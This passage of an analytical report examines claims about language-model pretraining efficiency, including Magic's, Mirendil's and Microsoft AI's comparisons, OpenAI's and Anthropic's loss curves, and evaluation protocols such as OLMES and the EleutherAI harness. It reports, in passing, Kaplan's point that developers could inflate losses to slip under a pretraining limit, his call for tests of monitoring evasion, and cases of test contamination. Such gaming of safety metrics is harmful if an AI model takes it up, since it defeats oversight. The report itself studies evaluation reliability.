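| Earlier Microsoft model | 23 | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
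| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |

All four tests rank the six models in the same order, which is reassuring because public benchmarks often disagree about models much further apart than these. The results are also more believable because Microsoft AI's model, MAI-Base-1, loses to DeepSeek V4 Pro on every test. Microsoft AI had used these tests during development, which should have favored its own model if any, but DeepSeek's model still predicted Microsoft's own code better.

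The comparison with Kimi K2 is less certain. Microsoft AI's lead in mathematics is 0.0009, or about 0.2%, although the company claims a clear advantage over models with a similar number of active parameters. Its lead on code is 0.0037, slightly less than the imaginary developer gained from 20 useless changes. The company gives no margins of error, and a new set of mathematics solutions could plausibly put Kimi K2 in front.

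Choosing rivals with a "similar number of active parameters" also favors MAI-Base-1. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, while MAI-Base-1 has about a trillion and uses 35 billion. The two need similar amounts of calculation per token, but MAI-Base-1 has far more room to store facts and needs far more memory to run. Beating Gemma is therefore weak evidence of the quality of Microsoft's training recipe.

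Two details about the checkpoints are unclear, and either could make the table unfair. Microsoft AI introduces the figures as its results "after pre-training". If that means before the 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, MAI-Base-1 was at a disadvantage against released base models that may already have had mid-training. Also, a footnote gives the name of the downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro model without the word "Base", which appears in the names for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. This may be a slip, but if Microsoft AI tested the post-trained version, DeepSeek's base model is probably further ahead than the table shows, because post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

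### When the software gets a rival wrong

A developer that reruns a rival's model also depends on the software that runs it. Large open models need programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which split the work across many chips. These programs contain several versions of the same calculation, called backends, and select one to suit the model and the chip. A faulty backend may shift the model's probabilities slightly. The text would still be fluent, so someone using the model for chat wouldn't notice, but a comparison of losses could be wrong.

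Magic found these faults by running rival models in both programs and on two kinds of NVIDIA chip, the GB200 and GB300. It links to public bug reports for vLLM. Using two programs helps but doesn't catch every fault, because they can share low-level code. Fireworks' check is stronger evidence because it used separate software.

Magic had good reason to be careful, because a small error in loss can greatly change a compute multiplier. Suppose a bug had raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured loss on private code by 2%, from 0.198 to 0.202 bits per byte. Magic would need roughly three times as much compute to match the lower figure, and its compute multiplier over DeepSeek on that test would fall from 48 to about 15.

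Faults in a developer's own software can have the opposite effect and make its model's loss too low. Many current models send each token to only a few of their experts. In some designs, an expert accepts a limited number of tokens at a time and the software drops the rest. If a later token can take an earlier token's place, whether the earlier one is dropped gives the model a hint about the text it is supposed to predict. Microsoft AI says that designers of these methods have to avoid such leaks, and it chose a method that drops no tokens.

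Fireworks checked the probabilities from rival models but not those from Magic's own models, so its check could not have caught an error in Magic's probabilities.

### Magic's claim to need fifty times less compute

Magic's announcement is the most detailed and ambitious of the recent claims by small companies. Its main claim, that Magic has matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, rests on a series of Magic's own models, each trained with about ten times more compute than the last. The table gives the results for the two largest models in bits per byte, and the multiplier Magic calculated from its fitted curve.

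| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, second-largest run | Magic, largest run | Multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.383 | 48 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29 |
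| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21 |
| Step-by-step mathematics solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 |

The second-largest run matches DeepSeek on code and comes very close on engineering and on the papers as a whole. On mathematics papers it is nearly 4% worse, which is a larger gap than the one between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on any of Microsoft's tests. "Fifty times" is therefore a fair summary of the code result and of the average paper, but 21 times is the better figure for mathematical writing.

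Magic's title makes a safer claim, that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient. The company tested four rival models on these seven sets of text, and the smallest of the 28 multipliers is 12, against the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash on mathematics papers. The claim would still hold if every multiplier were about 15% too high, but not if every multiplier were double its true value.

The table shows that Magic's largest run has a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all seven sets. By Magic's accounting, the run used about a fifth of DeepSeek's compute and cost around $4 million. This result is less dramatic than the headline but harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve or a decision about what counts as a match.

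Magic also says a model as good as its largest would cost over $100 million to train with DeepSeek's recipe. This claim is much more speculative, because only DeepSeek knows how its losses fall as it trains larger models.

On all seven sets, Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 1.7 to 1.9 times its multiplier over V4 Flash. The two DeepSeek models belong to the same generation and were presumably trained in much the same way, so the multipliers should be nearly equal if they measured only the quality of a recipe. For this reason alone, a claim of "48 times" should probably carry an uncertainty of a factor of two.

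Specialization also explains part of the advantage. Magic wants a model that writes code and does AI research, and it says it gave less priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. DeepSeek built a general-purpose model, so it had to spend some of its training on these subjects. A company that leaves them out can reach the same loss on code with less compute, even if its architecture and training methods are no better. Magic measured its efficiency on 167 subjects, including some it had neglected, but its headline result comes from subjects it cares about.

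Magic took several precautions that make the result stronger. It used a separate parser for the test documents and removed copies of open-source code from the private repositories. It then dropped any document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, or whose overall wording was too similar. This is a strict filter, as 96 characters is only about 16 English words.

The filter can only search Magic's training data, which probably biases the comparison against Magic. Some of the research papers may have been in DeepSeek's training data, which would make DeepSeek's loss on them too low and understate the multiplier. Magic chose recent papers with few citations to make this less likely. The private code should not be in any model's training data, but it includes Magic's own codebase. Engineers who write both a company's test code and its training software may have habits that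 appear in both.

The test on mathematics solutions is the weakest of the seven, because Kimi K3 wrote the solutions. DeepSeek V4 Pro already appeared in Microsoft's comparison in June 2026, and Moonshot's report on K3 dates from July, so K3's writing can't have influenced DeepSeek's model much. It could have reached a model that Magic trained later, through the web or through generated training text. Magic may have prevented this, but the mathematics multiplier of 127 is reliable only if it did. The test on computer science papers, where the multiplier is 120, does not have this problem.

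Independent tests by Microsoft AI give some support to Magic's figures for its rivals. Both companies measured Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on private text, and neither had an apparent reason to favour one model over the other. DeepSeek did better on all seven of Magic's sets and all four of Microsoft's. On code the gap was 1.5% in Magic's test and 3.1% in Microsoft's, and most of the other gaps were between 2% and 5%. If a software fault had badly damaged DeepSeek's results at Magic, the two companies would be unlikely to agree this well.

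Outsiders can't cross-check Magic's own column in this way. They can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and measure its loss on other code, but they have neither Magic's model nor the private repositories. The compute figure is just as hard to verify without the sizes of Magic's models and training sets. It also leaves out the many experiments that led to the final recipe. This omission is normal practice, but it matters when the argument is that a small company can compete cheaply.

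Magic also cites two efficiency gains over Kimi K2 that it could not measure itself, 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Muse Spark. Magic's multiplier over Kimi K2 on code is 31, and dividing it by these numbers would make Magic about 12 times as efficient as K3 and 9 times as efficient as Muse Spark. But the two gains are copied scores, with the usual weaknesses, so they show at most that Magic's lead over the newest recipes is probably smaller than its lead over the models it could download.

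### Mirendil-Base and code written by agents

Six weeks later another startup, founded by two former Anthropic researchers and based in San Francisco, made a similar claim. Mirendil (2026) reports that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a "competitive coding model" called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and agents wrote more than 99% of the project's code.

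Mirendil compared its base model, Mirendil-Base, with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, Inkling and NVIDIA's Nemotron 550B Base. On new code repositories, Kimi K3 had the lowest loss, at 0.193. Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, which is 15% higher, followed by GLM-5.3, DeepSeek and Nemotron. On Microsoft's code test, the worst of six models was only 8% behind the best. The two tests use different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Mirendil-Base is substantially behind Kimi K3.

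The gap may be even larger because, as 字母榜 points out, Kimi K3 had already been through post-training, and base models usually do better on this kind of test. Kimi K3's base model would probably have scored lower than 0.193. The same reasoning may weaken Mirendil's win over GLM-5.3, which isn't labeled "Base" in the comparison either. Mirendil's results against DeepSeek and Nemotron do compare base models with base models.

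Another objection, from the AI researcher Chenglei Si, is that a test on Mirendil's internal repositories favors models trained on agent-written code, because agents write those repositories. Such code has a recognizable style, with regular naming and many comments, so a model trained on a lot of it will predict new examples more accurately. DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's models may have trained on less of it, because less existed when those companies collected their data.

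In reply to the objection, Mirendil said it had also tested seven repositories from outside the company, none of them in the training data, according to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*. Averaged over the seven, Mirendil-Base again came second to Kimi K3, ahead of Nemotron, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. This answers the narrow form of the objection, because the result no longer depends on code from Mirendil's own agents.

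A test on code from new repositories may still favor models with more recent training data. By late 2026 agents were writing a lot of public code, and new repositories contain more of it than old ones. Mirendil used public data and no synthetic data, but that rule wouldn't keep out agent-written code posted on GitHub. More recent training data would also teach a model the latest versions of popular libraries, which new repositories are likely to use. Training data cutoffs can differ a lot between companies. Microsoft AI, for example, stopped collecting GitHub code in June 2025 for a model it presented a year later.

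How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants a model for today's code has good reason to prefer one that predicts today's code well, whoever wrote that code. But if fresher data produced the lead, DeepSeek could erase it by using its old recipe on new text, and the result would be little evidence of whether one researcher with agents can match a large team's methods. Mirendil could help settle whether fresher data produced the lead by reporting the loss separately for older repositories and for code that people wrote by hand.

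Mirendil-Base also specializes in code, which gives it an advantage in this comparison over general-purpose models like DeepSeek's. The company is open about this, and calling the model a "competitive coding model" is a narrower claim than Magic's, which was that it had matched a leading base model. Two larger versions were still in training in October, one 80% complete and the other 19%. They may provide better evidence because they will show whether the recipe keeps improving with scale.

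When Mirendil announced on November 12 that it had raised $1 billion, it still had only its own results to support its claims about Mirendil-Base. By then it had post-trained the base model into Fern, which can take in up to 10 million tokens at once. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported the next day that access to Fern was still "coming soon". Customers who try Fern will learn how well the finished model works, but they won't be able to check the 0.222 figure unless Mirendil also releases the base model or its token probabilities.

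## The loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Magic and Mirendil could download rival models and test them on the same text as their own. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this with each other's base models, because neither company releases them. Instead, in late 2026 each published the losses of its own models over several years. The figures are informative about each company's progress, but nobody can use them to tell which company has the better base model.

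### OpenAI's curve

In his post of 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict (or equivalently compress) a huge amount of text, and that loss is a way to track that process. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the exchange between the two companies, lists his other reasons for tracking loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores, and may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

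The table gives some of the values, taken from 机器之心 and from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 |
| o3 | about 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That forecast is hard to evaluate. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

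OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small and that chain-of-thought reasoning helps a model solve problems without reducing its loss. Pachocki's proposed limits would combine loss with other measurements.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with a curve that starts in 2023. 机器之心 gives these values.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
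| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and let o3 through. Kaplan thinks loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's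 Loss Curve*, 2026).

He also objects that developers could make their losses look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format that differs from the training text. The finished model might be just as good, and customers wouldn't care because they don't buy base models. Even if nobody cheats, two companies could make such choices for ordinary technical reasons and get different losses from equally good models.

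Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Even if he is right, this drawback doesn't affect whether two companies' losses are comparable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would cover what loss misses, but Anthropic's own comparison using it isn't fair either. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the 3-point lead is weak evidence that Claude is ahead.

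### Why the two curves cannot share an axis

The losses reported for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and Fable 5.2 (0.237) are not comparable because, as Faisal explains, each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan himself warns against putting them on one chart, which would suggest that Fable 5.2's errors were less than a third as large.

The units are the easiest difference to correct. OpenAI's figures appear to be losses per token, which depend on the tokenizer. If OpenAI's tokenizer averages 3.5 bytes per token on this code, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would be about 0.31 bits per byte. If Anthropic's values were already in bits per byte, OpenAI's newest released model would then have about the same loss as Claude 1, from March 2023. That can't be right, so converting the units isn't enough to make the curves comparable.

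The larger problem is that the two companies used different text. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, says that each company tested its models on its own code, and some codebases are much easier to predict than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss was 0.240 bits per byte on Microsoft's code and 16% lower, at 0.202, on Magic's private code. Microsoft may have tested the post-trained version, which could explain some of this difference. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, so a change of codebase can affect the loss about as much as all the progress between those two models.

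No single conversion factor would fix this, because the factor would differ between models. One codebase may be mostly Python for training models and another mostly code for websites, and a model can be better at one than the other.

Outsiders also do not know how much of the test text each model had effectively seen. Both companies can keep the test files out of training. But, as with Magic's and Mirendil's private code, engineers' habits, agent-written code and copied open-source files could still favour a company's own models and lower their losses by amounts that outsiders cannot estimate.

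Comparing the slopes of the two curves, which Kaplan considers safe, still requires care. A fall of 0.1 nats per token isn't the same as a fall of 0.1 bits per byte, so the slopes have to be expressed as percentages. Those percentages depend on how much of each text is unpredictable for any model. Suppose two texts both start with a loss of 0.90, but the lowest possible loss is 0.50 for one and 0.20 for the other. If a better model removes a fifth of the avoidable loss on each, the loss falls by 9% on the first text and 16% on the second. A company with more predictable code would therefore appear to be progressing faster.

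### Comparisons within one curve

Most of these problems disappear when one company tests successive models on the same text. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first, and he wants every leading developer, including Google, to publish its curve. He reads OpenAI's curve as showing that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress in that period would then have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

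The small test set matters less here because unusually easy files would help every model. But the files may still not be representative of code in general.

Changes in training data are harder to dismiss, even within one company. Patel and Han estimated that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training small models 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI presumably changed its data a great deal over 13 models. If it added more code, its models' loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text.

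The tokenizer concern that Mowshowitz reports arises with GPT-4o, when OpenAI replaced its cl100k tokenizer with o200k. The new tokenizer's larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, so an equally skilled model would have a higher loss per token.

Suppose o200k splits OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens and the published figures ignore this. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.859 per old token. The improvement from GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, so there would be real progress in the part of the curve that looks flat. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, because it came long after the switch. Only another new tokenizer could have produced that fall artificially, by splitting the code into about 18% more tokens to turn a loss of 0.90 into 0.761. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the test code's size in bytes and each model's token count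 for it.

Comparisons between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 don't depend on this switch, and neither do comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The dates are also inconsistent. The companies plot released models by release date, but they can plot an internal model as soon as they have tested it. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released later. Mixing the two kinds of date makes the end of a curve look steeper than it would if all the models were dated the same way.

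Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help show whether the newer models improved because OpenAI used more compute for each run or because it improved its training methods. Anthropic has given a partial answer for its own models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train, and Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has made total compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss.

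### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article, reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the tokenizer concern is justified and o200k saves 5% of tokens, the ratio would be roughly four.

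The steep line covers only about nine months, and forecasts depend heavily on whether it continues. The table shows when OpenAI would reach Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range, starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026. The middle row uses the average fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Assumed fall per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | February 2027 | March 2027 |
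| 0.057 (average over four years) | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | May 2028 | April 2029 |

The middle row would make most sense if OpenAI had merely been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes this as the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed its problems and applied the improvements all at once, using computing power that had built up. A model called Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's chart, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw also estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run.

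Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before the bend and 19% a year after it. Anthropic's fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 18% a year from April to November 2026.

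Catching up doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. But the 18% figure depends on the unreleased November model. The drop in loss from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 was only about half the drop from Mythos Preview to the November model. Given so few models, gw's account seems to explain OpenAI's flat years well but 2026 only partly.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. One version of the objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have trained recent models with more focus on code. Ivanov thinks this doesn't matter much, because his results for 19 open models were nearly the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other writing. His results are useful evidence against a general problem with code, but they can't show whether OpenAI shifted its training data towards code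 in early 2026. His models also range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so they would tend to rank similarly on any kind of text. OpenAI could test Ord's idea by publishing the same curve for text unrelated to programming. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but accepts that it could be.

Finished models didn't show the same acceleration, which is also puzzling. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends at the matching time. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Using output tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss much, and the balance between the two kinds of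 improvement has shifted over time at OpenAI.

This hypothesis fits the flat years well, since o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. It is less convincing for 2026. For the indexes to keep rising at a steady rate, progress in using output tokens would have had to slow down at about the time pretraining sped up. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power to pretraining, but Techkoll's account contains no direct evidence of this. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says its notes receive less review than its research reports.

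### What a common test text would require

Pachocki wants loss to be used to compare developers, which would require them to test their models on the same text. Ivanov's comparison is the closest working example, because he ran all 19 open models himself on the same recent text. He published his code but withheld the text for copyright reasons. Anyone who collects the text again may get slightly different documents, so he offers the exact data on request.

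Comparing loss on held-out text is much harder when the models are closed. If OpenAI supplied the text, Anthropic would reasonably suspect that it favored OpenAI's models. An outside body could hold the text instead, but a company that received it to run its own tests could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Loss is so sensitive to leaked text that even one copy in the training data could distort the comparison, so the outside body would have to stop using the text once a developer had seen it.

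Using new text for each round would solve that problem, but the points on the curve would no longer be comparable, because a model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. The companies could fix this by running several older models on the new text, if they had kept the weights. OpenAI's curve goes back to GPT-3.5, which suggests that this is feasible. The older models would still be at some disadvantage on recent text, because it mentions events and software libraries from after they were trained.

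Kaplan proposes embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access similar to that of employees, and 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them. An evaluator could bring the held-out text into the company, run the saved base models on it and publish only the total loss and the number of bytes, without the weights leaving the company. The evaluator would need to make sure that the company's servers kept no copy of the text and that the company supplied the right checkpoint, from the same stage of training as its rival's.

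Evaluators with access to both companies could also test each company's models on the other's private code. If each company's models did better on that company's own code, that would reveal a home advantage and give some idea of its size. If one company's model did better on both, home advantage couldn't explain its lead. But each company would have to let its code run on a competitor's computers.

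## Shared protocols and outside checks

A shared protocol gives exact instructions for running a test. Even an evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic would need these instructions, because two careful people can get different scores from the same model. Outsiders can follow the same protocol to check a claim if they can also get the model's weights and the test.

### Getting the same number twice

A second team can't reproduce a score from the benchmark's name alone. Gu and colleagues collected five published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B, ranging from 48.8 to 67.6. Some of the testers hadn't fully described their methods.

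To get the same score, the team needs the same version of the questions, the exact prompt (including spaces and line breaks), the same solved examples in the same order, and the same scoring rule. It should also read the scoring code, because Open Evals found tests labelled "exact match" in which the program compared only the beginning or end of the model's answer with the key.

The team also has to know which checkpoint to load, since a model's page may offer dozens. The version is harder to identify with closed models. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that a company can change the model behind its interface without outsiders knowing, so an old score may not describe the current version.

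Even with the same code and weights, two runs may give slightly different scores. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the program that runs the model and the number of questions it processes at once. Loading the weights at lower precision, to save memory, usually causes larger errors. These differences can change the model's answer when two options are almost equally likely. If a 1,000-question test has six near-ties, rounding can move the score by up to 0.6 percentage points. A protocol should therefore state the precision, software and hardware, and a second team should accept a very close score as a successful check.

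### OLMES and olmo-eval

Gu and colleagues published their standard, OLMES, in 2024. It covers ten multiple-choice tests and fixes nearly all of these choices.

| Choice | Rule in OLMES |
|---|---|
| Questions | The test set if its answers are public, otherwise the validation set; for most tests with over 1,500 questions, a sample of 1,000 with a published random seed |
| Prompt | Exact published text for each test |
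| Solved examples | Five per test, chosen by hand, with a balanced mix of answer letters |
| Scoring | A fixed cloze rule for each test; the better of the cloze and letter scores counts |
| MMLU average | The mean of the 57 subject scores |
| Input length | At most 2,048 tokens |
| Precision | The model's default |

The rules even cover whether to count the space before an answer. The team also released its code, which settles anything the written rules leave open. The team did not standardize the chip or the batch size, and it left the handling of near-ties for later.

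The 1,000-question samples are the most questionable choice for close comparisons. Gu and colleagues argue that differences in prompts affect scores more than the extra questions would. That is a good reason not to trust small gaps, but sampling error still matters once everyone uses the same prompt. For a model that scores 80% on HellaSwag, using 1,000 of the 10,042 questions raises the standard error from 0.4 points to 1.3, so a developer claiming a one-point lead should run the whole test.

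OLMES doesn't cover written answers, which most mathematics and code tests require. Ai2 built on the standard with olmo-eval, released in June 2026, which also supports tests where a model writes and runs code or uses a search tool. One file defines the questions, prompt and scoring, and a separate setting controls how the model runs, so a tester can give a model a search tool without changing the test. The software saves every run and its settings in the same format, so developers can find out months later exactly how they got a score.

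Ai2 made olmo-eval for developers who constantly change their models and tests, so it allows far more choices than OLMES does. Two teams that use it can still pick different prompts, so a developer that cites olmo-eval should also publish its settings.

### EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a program for running almost any test on almost any model. Its maintainers supply a default prompt and scoring method for each test but leave the choice of tests to users. The program has over 60 benchmarks, and its users include NVIDIA and Cohere, according to the project's page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*.

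In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) drew on three years of maintaining the Language Model Evaluation Harness. They complained mainly that developers left out details that change scores. For example, they could find no description of the prompt behind the ARC-Challenge scores reported for Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. They tried several prompts, and only one with lettered options gave similar results.

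Many benchmarks also have no official method for testing today's models, because their creators designed them for older systems that researchers fine-tuned on each test. Each team that adapts such a test makes its own decisions, a process Biderman and colleagues compare to a game of telephone.

Researchers can also disagree about how to score a benchmark that has an official method. The original MMLU program pools all the questions, which gives more weight to subjects with more questions. Biderman and colleagues consider this correct and warn that giving each subject equal weight can change a score by several points. OLMES gives them equal weight, and Gu and colleagues found that this usually makes little difference. Either way, a developer reporting an MMLU score should say which average it used.

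When others disagree about which method to use, the maintainers give priority to whatever the people who train models agree on, ahead of the benchmark's official code, mostly for practical reasons. Developers are hard to persuade, and many don't release their models, so the only way to get comparable scores is to copy their method. This makes the harness more useful, but it also gives developers some control over how everyone else tests their models.

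The program is still changing. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list the changes in version 0.4.12, released in May 2026. Earlier code deleted bracketed text from some answers in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, which damaged mathematical expressions. It also left out the body of some questions in RACE, a reading test. Scores from before and after these fixes are not strictly comparable, so a report of results from the EleutherAI harness is incomplete without the version number.

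In a preview of version 0.5, testers can add the format to a test's name, as in "arc_easy@cloze". If people copy these names into their tables, readers will at least know which format each score came from. The maintainers also warn on the project's page that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's library. They treat the latter as the reference and supply a script for comparing the two, which anyone testing a rival's model with vLLM should run.

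### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its own researchers tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, many reports came without code, and others used prompts chosen to give the models the best chance of scoring well. The company decided to run every model itself, using the same questions in the same order, the same version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness and the same hardware.

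Hugging Face ran the tests itself, so developers did not score their own submissions. A small team could submit a model and see it ranked beside Meta's under the same conditions. Hugging Face tested more than 7,500 models in about a year, and over two million people visited its leaderboard in ten months.

Keeping the same version of the software also preserved its mistakes. On GSM8K, the program stopped a model's answer at the first colon, so a model that began with "Here is the solution:" never reached the solution. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but did well on much harder mathematics when Hugging Face changed its tests. The comparison was unfair to these models even though every model had faced the same rule. EleutherAI also kept updating its harness, and people who used newer versions got scores that didn't match the leaderboard's.

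By mid-2024 the original tests had become too easy, and some models showed signs of having trained on the questions. Hugging Face replaced all the tests and began rescaling scores before averaging them, so that the score expected from guessing became zero. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages by 26 to 25, but its 52 is barely above the 50 expected from guessing. After rescaling, with scores below chance counted as zero, B leads by 5 to 2.

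The new version also had problems, especially for base models. One of its six tests, IFEval, measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, which base models haven't learned to do. Open Evals also reports that Llama 3.1 models wrote correct answers to hard mathematics problems but scored poorly, because they kept using the answer format from GSM8K even when the solved examples showed a different one.

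Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025 after testing over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. An employee who posts as burtenshaw announced the closure and argued that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than relying on one company. Cost probably mattered too. The leaderboard ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's research cluster, and the company had already introduced voting to decide which models to test first. It would also have had to replace the tests again as models improved.

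The four leaderboards that burtenshaw recommended as replacements cover chatbots, vision models, AI agents, and models that grade other models' answers. None of them is a common test for base models. One user complained that developers could no longer compare their own models with official figures.

In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals as a replacement for its old leaderboard. Hugging Face ran the models itself for the old leaderboard, but Community Evals gathers results that other people report. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), a benchmark's owner can publish a file specifying how to run the test, and the site then collects scores from the pages of individual models. The site keeps a history of changes, so a developer can't quietly replace a score.

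EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh, collects results in a similar shared format. It marks results as verified when an organization submits them through its own Hugging Face account. This shows who submitted a score, but it doesn't mean that anyone else has reproduced it.

### Public tests leak and private tests need trust

Anyone can run a public test and look for mistakes in it. Because MMLU is public, researchers were able to find wrong answers in it and questions that referred to missing documents. But developers' web crawlers can also collect public tests, and some recent base models can reproduce much of HumanEval.

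A private test avoids most of this, as long as it stays private. But outsiders have to trust its owner about the quality of the questions, the scoring and the choice of which results to publish, and trust that nobody else has seen the questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was supposed to be private, but Open Evals notes that OpenAI appears to have had access to part of it.

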